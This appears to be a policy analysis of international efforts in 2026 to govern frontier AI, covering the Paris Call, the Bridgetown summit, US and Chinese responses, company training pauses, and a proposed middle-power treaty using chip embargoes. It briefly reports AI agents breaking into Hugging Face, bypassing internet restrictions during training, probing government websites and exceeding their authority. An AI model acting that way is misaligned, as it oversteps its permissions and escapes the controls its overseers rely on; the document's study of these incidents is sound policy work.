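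Two weeks later, in a video message to a summit in Barbados, Macron said that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. By then eleven AI leaders had signed the call, along with the eighteen heads of state and government. His proposal would give Google and Meta a commercial reason to sign, but they would only be promising to develop frontier AI carefully.

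France has its own reasons for wanting both rules for advanced AI and access to it. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to take them offline. Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. At the General Assembly in September he proposed that countries jointly invest in an advanced open-source model so that none would become a vassal of a great power. If France built a frontier model, it would become a developer state itself.

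The UN and the Barbadian government's summit in Bridgetown on 23 November had a wider membership and a looser aim. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips.

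Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* says the organisers never meant the summit to adopt a treaty or binding rules. The Berliner Zeitung called the outcome a political appeal without firm financial pledges and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than a single global model. He told reporters that the purpose was not "to stop innovation".

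| Initiative | Known backers | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian and Finnish call, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Tests before release, shared incident reports, a possible UN institution | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies at launch, later 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders | Common evaluations, published results, shutdown mechanisms, clearer liability | None |
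| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | The UN and Barbados as hosts | More investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, alongside Guterres's request for a global framework | None |

Poorer countries' interest in AI also makes it harder to win support for a ban. According to figures a UN official presented before the summit, rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every country to be able to build and use AI on its own terms. She also said that a government buying an AI system should be able to switch it off, and that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. A small country could enforce the first demand through its contracts, without a treaty. Both demands would give buyers more control over AI without stigmatizing its development.

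### How Washington and Beijing have responded

Trump did not treat the September call as an accusation he had to answer. In a speech to the General Assembly the day after the call launched, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI and compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change. He also hoped other countries would adopt the name "Super Intelligence", which he said sounded better and was more accurate.

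The US government takes some dangers from AI seriously. Its June order against Anthropic, which was based on a security concern, took the company's best models off the market within days. The administration can evidently restrain a developer when it sees a threat to the United States. But it refuses to give any foreign or international body a say in such decisions, and it is meanwhile drawing supplier states into its own supply-chain pact.

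China has been more willing to sign general declarations. In February 2025, at an earlier summit in Paris, it and 57 other countries signed a statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). That July, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and published an action plan that gives the UN a central role and stresses poorer countries' access to the technology. But it did not join either the Norwegian and Finnish call or the Paris Call when they were launched.

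China's record suggests that it prefers global governance agreements that promise access to AI and place few demands on Chinese companies. Because China says it wants international rules, campaigners can press it to explain why it rejects a particular set. But China gives up little by supporting such rules while the United States refuses to take part. A treaty that required Chinese laboratories to stop training AI models would test that support much better than another declaration.

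The United States and China have meanwhile begun to discuss AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement referred to a dialogue on AI. In November the two leaders agreed that people should keep control of military AI, according to VOA.

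The announcement came four days after the Norwegian and Finnish call, but the call is unlikely to have produced it. Officials usually prepare the results of such a summit well in advance, and both governments had a direct interest in preventing an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. Moscow and Washington set up their nuclear hotline for much the same reason in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and continued to build warheads. The incident channel does not currently limit either government's AI development, though it might later help them verify a halt.

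Supporters of the autonomous weapons campaign could reasonably claim some credit for the statement on military AI, since they have spent thirteen years making human control the standard by which people judge such weapons. But the American government endorsed the principle of human control the same autumn that it founded a command for autonomous warfare and opposed binding rules in Geneva. Countries that stayed out of the mine ban similarly praised its aim while keeping their mines.

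### Restraint by American companies

American developers did slow down in 2026, which makes it tempting to think that disapproval was working. The order of events counts against this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some of its riskier training for several weeks |
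| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets around restrictions on its internet access during training |
| 21 September | Norway and Finland launch their call |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses further training of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 9 November | Macron launches the Paris Call |

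The first pauses came before any of the three initiatives. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the pauses as steps to strengthen safeguards. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Støre said that he and Stubb had acted because people in AI companies were voicing concern, so here the developers seem to have influenced the governments.

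OpenAI's September pause is the only one that followed a declaration so closely that the declaration might have prompted it. The company attributed the pause to the breach on 20 September, the day before the call, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, the company was reacting to its own systems. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

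Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is closer to an argument about norms. It asks companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. It argues for a slower advance but does not ask companies to give up the goal. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted investment and development to continue at speed, so the industry had no shared view of what a responsible company does.

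The pauses were also limited. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and said it would end its September pause once it was confident that it had better safeguards. A company that stops because its controls have failed can start again once it fixes them. A stigma would have to persist after the controls were fixed, and the developers' conduct in 2026 gives little sign that it would.

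Fear of blame may still have played a part. Both companies published accounts of their failures, which they might not have done if they did not care what others thought. But they had most reason to worry about their audience in the United States, where customers can cancel contracts, courts can award damages, and officials can take a model offline, as happened to Anthropic in June.

Google and Meta's choices support the same conclusion. Both signed the White House accord on 29 September, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called it "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. Neither company signed the Paris Call when it launched six weeks later. The Paris Call has more demanding terms, including published test results, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the simplest explanation is that a request from their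 own president mattered more to them than one from Macron.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that an incident can also help advance a norm. The September call mentioned AI systems that had got around safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and 22 leaders might not have signed it without those incidents. The Hugging Face breach had an identifiable victim and a short causal chain, which the case for a superintelligence ban has lacked. It led governments to ask for testing and oversight. A worse incident might lead them to go further, but no government proposed a ban treaty in response to this one, even though it was serious enough for OpenAI to stop training.

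### Two months of declarations

Frontier AI diplomacy of this kind is very new. The nuclear ban took more than four years from its first humanitarian conference to an agreed text, and the mine ban took five from the start of its international campaign. A statement from September was very unlikely to change Chinese or American policy by November, so its failure to do so is weak evidence against the stigma method.

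The declarations are better evidence of what the signatories want now. States that do not develop frontier AI are willing to criticise how companies build it, and they can gather signatures quickly. They have not asked anyone to stop building it, and most have not yet given anything up themselves. More signatures on similar texts would add little to this evidence.

More could become clear in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 and Guterres's deadline for a framework falls in November. If a signatory barred a company from selling a model that independent experts had not tested, the signatory would be giving up something it wanted for the sake of the principle, and the company would lose revenue.

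## Treaty designs that replace stigma with economic pressure

Barring an untested model from one country's market would cost a developer some sales. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding treaty that would apply economic pressure on a much larger scale. Its authors think middle powers can neither compete in a race to superintelligence nor talk a superpower out of one. They want a coalition to start without the United States and China and make staying outside so costly that both eventually give in.

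### What the middle-power treaty would do

The treaty leaves inspections to a separate verification framework, and its drafters suggest using articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. The coalition's task is to press other countries to accept that framework.

Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members. The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does forbid its members to sell certain chemicals to non-members. A chip embargo would hurt sellers more than a chemical embargo does, and it could also hurt buyers more because few companies can make advanced AI chips.

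Members would also restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The restrictions would apply to whole countries, unlike Macron's plan to tie market access to the Paris Call, which would distinguish between companies. A careful American laboratory would therefore lose its European customers along with a careless one. Chinese developers who publish their models for anyone to download would be less affected, because a ban on downloads is hard to enforce and takes little revenue from a company that gives its model away.

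The treaty would define certain kinds of AI research as red lines and attach a penalty to each. The penalties would rise with the danger, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation. All members would impose them at the same time. The drafters want outsiders to know beforehand what penalty each step would bring, and they want any retaliation to fall on the coalition as a whole.

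If sanctions failed, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence, on the grounds that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers imminent attacks, and few would currently count a training run as an imminent attack. Members could adopt the broader reading among themselves, but the United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution that endorses it.

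These duties would apply only once the signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. A smaller coalition would antagonise both superpowers while having little leverage over either. Once the coalition passes that threshold, the drafters expect something like the tipping process in Barrett's model. They hope one superpower will eventually join because it could then help the coalition cripple the other's programme.

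That hope is more plausible for the United States than for China. If the United States joined, the coalition would control almost every source of advanced chips and could hold China back severely. If China joined first, the United States would still design most of the world's AI chips and own a huge stock of them, so China would be giving up its own programme for a much less certain halt in the United States.

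### Which countries reach both thresholds

The International Monetary Fund put world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion, and the United Nations put world population at about 8.2 billion. The treaty would therefore need members with roughly $23 trillion of output and 1.65 billion people. These groups show what meeting those requirements would take, with output measured at market exchange rates and the 27 EU countries counted together.

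| Group | World GDP | World population | Reaches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa | 7% | 28% | No |
| EU, Britain, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh | 26% | 20% | Yes, narrowly |

The EU and India could activate the treaty by themselves. Without India, a coalition could activate it only by recruiting several of the next most populous countries, and it would fall short again if Bangladesh alone left. The EU is about as hard to replace. Without it, India, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, South Korea, Mexico, Australia and Indonesia would all have to join to get just past the GDP threshold.

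These thresholds are wrong for an embargo, because a large population may give the coalition legitimacy but no chips to withhold. The EU and India together would include the Dutch maker of lithography machines but not Taiwan or South Korea, so the treaty could take effect while its members had no say over where most new AI chips went.

### MIRI's case for partial membership

MIRI argues that a halt could work even if some countries refuse it, because a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could hold back the rest. Outsiders could not buy chips or the machines to make them. They could not secretly rent computing power from members either, because members would gather their chips into monitored clusters. Outsiders' own chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. An assistance clause would make it illegal for members' citizens and companies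 to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere. The coalition would also offer new members supervised computing for useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs.

This is a good argument for dealing with a late, isolated holdout. But MIRI assumes that the United States and China both join early, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. It says membership is vital for countries with very large numbers of advanced chips, and it expects the two superpowers to use their trade and technology to bring others in.

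Without the United States and China, most of those advantages would work against the coalition. The two countries have about 90% of the world's computing power, so unmonitored chips would far outnumber monitored ones. MIRI also notes that monitoring non-members is expensive, especially for small countries with little intelligence capacity. A middle-power coalition would have to monitor the two countries best able to hide a project. MIRI's argument therefore doesn't show that a treaty without them would work.

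### Who could cut off whom

A middle-power coalition would depend on its suppliers, and they are spread across a few countries.

| Item | Main suppliers | What the coalition could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Very little |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most new AI chips, if Taiwan took part |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | New machines, spare parts and servicing |
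| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Most of the supply, but not Micron's |

Taiwan matters most, and it would be the hardest to recruit. It is not a UN member, and China would object to any treaty that admitted it as a state. Taiwan also relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. The treaty would require Taiwan to cut off both its main protector and TSMC's largest market.

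Even with Taiwan's help, an embargo would limit a developer's growth more than its present ability. A million of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, a thousand times MIRI's proposed limit for a training run. The largest American companies probably have at least that much computing power. A company that had planned to double its stock every year would have a quarter of the planned number after two years. That would be a serious handicap, but the company could keep training.

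The existing chips would also not disappear quickly. If one in ten failed each year (an invented figure), 59% would still work after five years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. On those assumptions, the effective computing power of the remaining chips would grow 2.7-fold each year, even as their number shrank. An embargo would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, but a treaty that restricted only hardware would still become less effective over time.

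Withholding lithography machines works more slowly than withholding chips, because factories can keep using the machines they have. Refusing to service those machines may work better. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes a three-year Chinese stockpile of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind than EUV. According to the article, yields, the share of chips that work, would start to fall 12 to 18 months after servicing stopped. A developer that expected to reach superintelligence within two or three years might wait out a sanction that slow.

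The United States has considerable legal power over these firms. In 2020 it extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. ASML's EUV machines use a light source developed in San Diego, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American equipment and design software. The rules let the United States block sales, but not force ASML to sell to an American customer against Dutch orders. Washington could still answer an embargo by withholding parts and software, which would hurt the suppliers' own factories. The United States also makes some chips at home, including at TSMC's plants in Arizona and Intel's factories.

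The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would extend this reach. It aims to restrict ASML's sales and servicing of DUV machines in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The Netherlands will evidently resist American instructions about its most valuable company, but it is doing so to keep selling to China. The middle-power treaty would require it to stop selling to both China and the United States.

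A treaty could give export controls a better justification. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns that controls aimed at particular countries undermine the legitimacy of the international export-control regimes, which apply the same security standards to everyone. A rule against supplying any country that refuses inspections would come closer to that approach than the MATCH Act does. The Dutch government might find such a rule easier to defend at home, although ASML would lose the same customers.

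China would have less to lose from a new embargo because it is already under American and allied controls. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, produces AI chips for Huawei with DUV machines, at higher cost and lower yields than TSMC. MIRI describes China's progress in replacing foreign suppliers as slow. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Ending DUV servicing would still hurt China, but it could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it has in other disputes.

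The suppliers already use some of their leverage against China, and this supports the American effort to stay ahead. The treaty would mainly add pressure on the United States, the kind its most important members would be least willing to apply.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025.

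In the text printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call safeguarding sensitive technology and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour, and they plan working groups on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and the wider use of AI. They also stress coordinated efforts against economic coercion and supply-chain disruptions, and an embargo on American AI companies would clearly be both.

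The American pact's membership is as awkward for the middle-power treaty as its text. Its members include South Korea, which makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and India, which offers by far the easiest way to reach the population threshold. A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. Their signatures would add ASML's home country and tie the EU to the pact alongside India. Together, the EU and India form the smallest coalition in the table above. Taiwan was not among the ten signatories, but its dependence on American arms gives Washington more influence over it than any declaration could.

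The pact also competes with the UN for these countries' attention. Jacob Helberg, the American official who created Pax Silica, presents it as an alternative to UN efforts such as the Global Digital Compact, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Asked about the new declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reported.

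The signatures are limited evidence of where these governments stand. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, which harshly criticizes the EU's entry as vassalage, acknowledges that the group's founding declaration is not binding. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and continued to fight the MATCH Act. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration less than two months after backing the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models, so they evidently see no conflict between the two. These governments currently want a secure place in the AI industry, but that might change if they came to believe that the industry could kill their citizens.

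### Objections to the middle-power treaty

The United States can pressure the coalition's members one at a time, offering one a trade deal and threatening another with tariffs until someone leaves. One of the drafters, replying to this criticism online, called it a good point that they had not had time to address in the first version of the proposal. The drafter suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but thought conviction would matter more, because a government that expects even a safe superintelligence to end its country's independence would be difficult to bribe.

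That reply is reasonable, but it makes the treaty depend on a change of belief, at least among its members, which economic pressure was supposed to make unnecessary. Heavy exit penalties could also discourage governments from joining. And if a single major supplier resumed sales, it would break much of the embargo.

Military dependence makes this worse. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in an essay on interest.co.nz that middle powers can hedge between the superpowers more easily in trade than in security. The United States has already used Europe's need for American protection to win trade concessions and pressure Denmark over Greenland. Japan, South Korea and the Baltic states would have to weigh the threat of a possible superintelligence against the existing threat from a hostile neighbour.

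The drafters answer this in a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which calls reliance on a superpower the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a war with its rival. Even then, the ally would have no defence against the superpower. This is a strong argument for a government that expects superintelligence soon, but a government that doubts it will arrive would see only the loss of its protector.

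Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has published a rival plan that uses the same leverage for the opposite purpose. It advises middle powers to help the United States beat China, demand access to frontier AI in return, and threaten to send chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses. Forethought also advises them to ask for a pause if one superpower is heading for total dominance, but warns that the United States may refuse. This bargain fits what supplier states now want much better than an embargo does. It would also speed up frontier development, because the suppliers would agree to keep providing chips.

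Another objection is that sanctions may not deter a leader who believes the winner takes everything. The companion paper predicts that once AI automates most AI research, the leading country's advantage can only grow until no other country can resist it. If a government values that prize at 1,000 and thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, it would accept sanctions costing up to 400, more than any plausible trade loss. The drafters concede that even complete economic isolation might fail at that stage, which is why they want the treaty early and include the right to use force.

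A chip embargo meets this objection better than a tariff or an import ban because it reduces the government's chance of winning as well as raising the cost. If it cut that chance from 40% to 20%, the largest sanctions the government would accept would fall from 400 to 200. But an embargo that slowed both superpowers equally might leave each one's chance of winning unchanged. Both could also see the coalition approaching the 20% activation threshold and stockpile chips and machines before the controls began.

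The danger of escalation is the hardest to answer. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a country that sees its rival about to win is likely to attack first, which could start a highly destructive war. The treaty would give more countries a reason to watch for that moment and a legal argument for striking then. Its drafters hope that clear red lines and a united response would prevent miscalculation. Clear red lines help when the threat behind them is believable, but few middle powers could credibly threaten a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Even Britain, which has nuclear weapons, draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy.

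The drafters accept that they may need these measures. One said it would be surprising if a coalition formed quickly enough to avoid using any of them, and hoped that sanctions would give middle powers time to build a military deterrent. A minister who signed on that basis would accept some risk of war with a nuclear superpower to prevent a danger that many officials still consider speculative.

### Easier ways for Washington and Beijing to join

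A coalition could instead prepare for the day when the United States and China want to stop, for example by having a treaty text ready. Several drafts already exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a company intended.

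A finished text could save months in a crisis, but it would quickly become outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP written in 2025 would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² by 2028 to be equally strict. MIRI tries to solve this by letting a technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, subject to objections from the Executive Council. A treaty that middle powers drafted alone might also reflect their interests too closely, and the United States and China would probably insist on rewriting the parts about who inspects whom.

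Shared work on verification would stay useful longer. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors would at first need physical access to chips, because methods for checking them remotely are at an early stage. Middle powers could test these remote methods in their own data centres and publish the results. They would not need anyone's permission, and neither superpower would have a reason to punish them.

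Nuclear arms control has a good precedent for this. In 1976, on a Swedish initiative, scientists from several countries began working out how to detect underground nuclear tests with a worldwide network of seismic stations. When governments started negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1994, they already had a tested design for monitoring it. AI is harder to monitor in one respect, because a training run doesn't shake the ground in other countries as an explosion does. Inspectors would need the developer states' cooperation to check anything that mattered.

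The United States and China have begun to discuss related questions themselves. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work on ways to share methods for testing advanced AI, according to VOA, although their emergency channel for AI incidents was not yet working. Neutral experts could contribute testing methods that neither side would suspect the other of designing.

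The third option is to make the main duties conditional. Members would sign a ban now, but its limits on training would bind nobody until both the United States and China had ratified it. A government that would stop only if its rival stopped could sign first without falling behind. This design suits the trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* describes. The Dutch poll on the nuclear ban also suggests that voters may prefer it to joining alone. Other countries would have no reason to fear retaliation, because they would not be imposing sanctions on anyone.

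The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has such a condition, since it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China signed it that year but have never ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Yet its monitoring network is running and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and as of 2025 no other country had openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The large nuclear powers had already tested enough to trust their designs, so they had little to lose by stopping, even without a binding treaty. AI developers, by contrast, still learn something they want to know from each new training run. Under a conditional ban, they would probably keep training until both governments decided to stop, but those governments would then have a treaty ready to sign.
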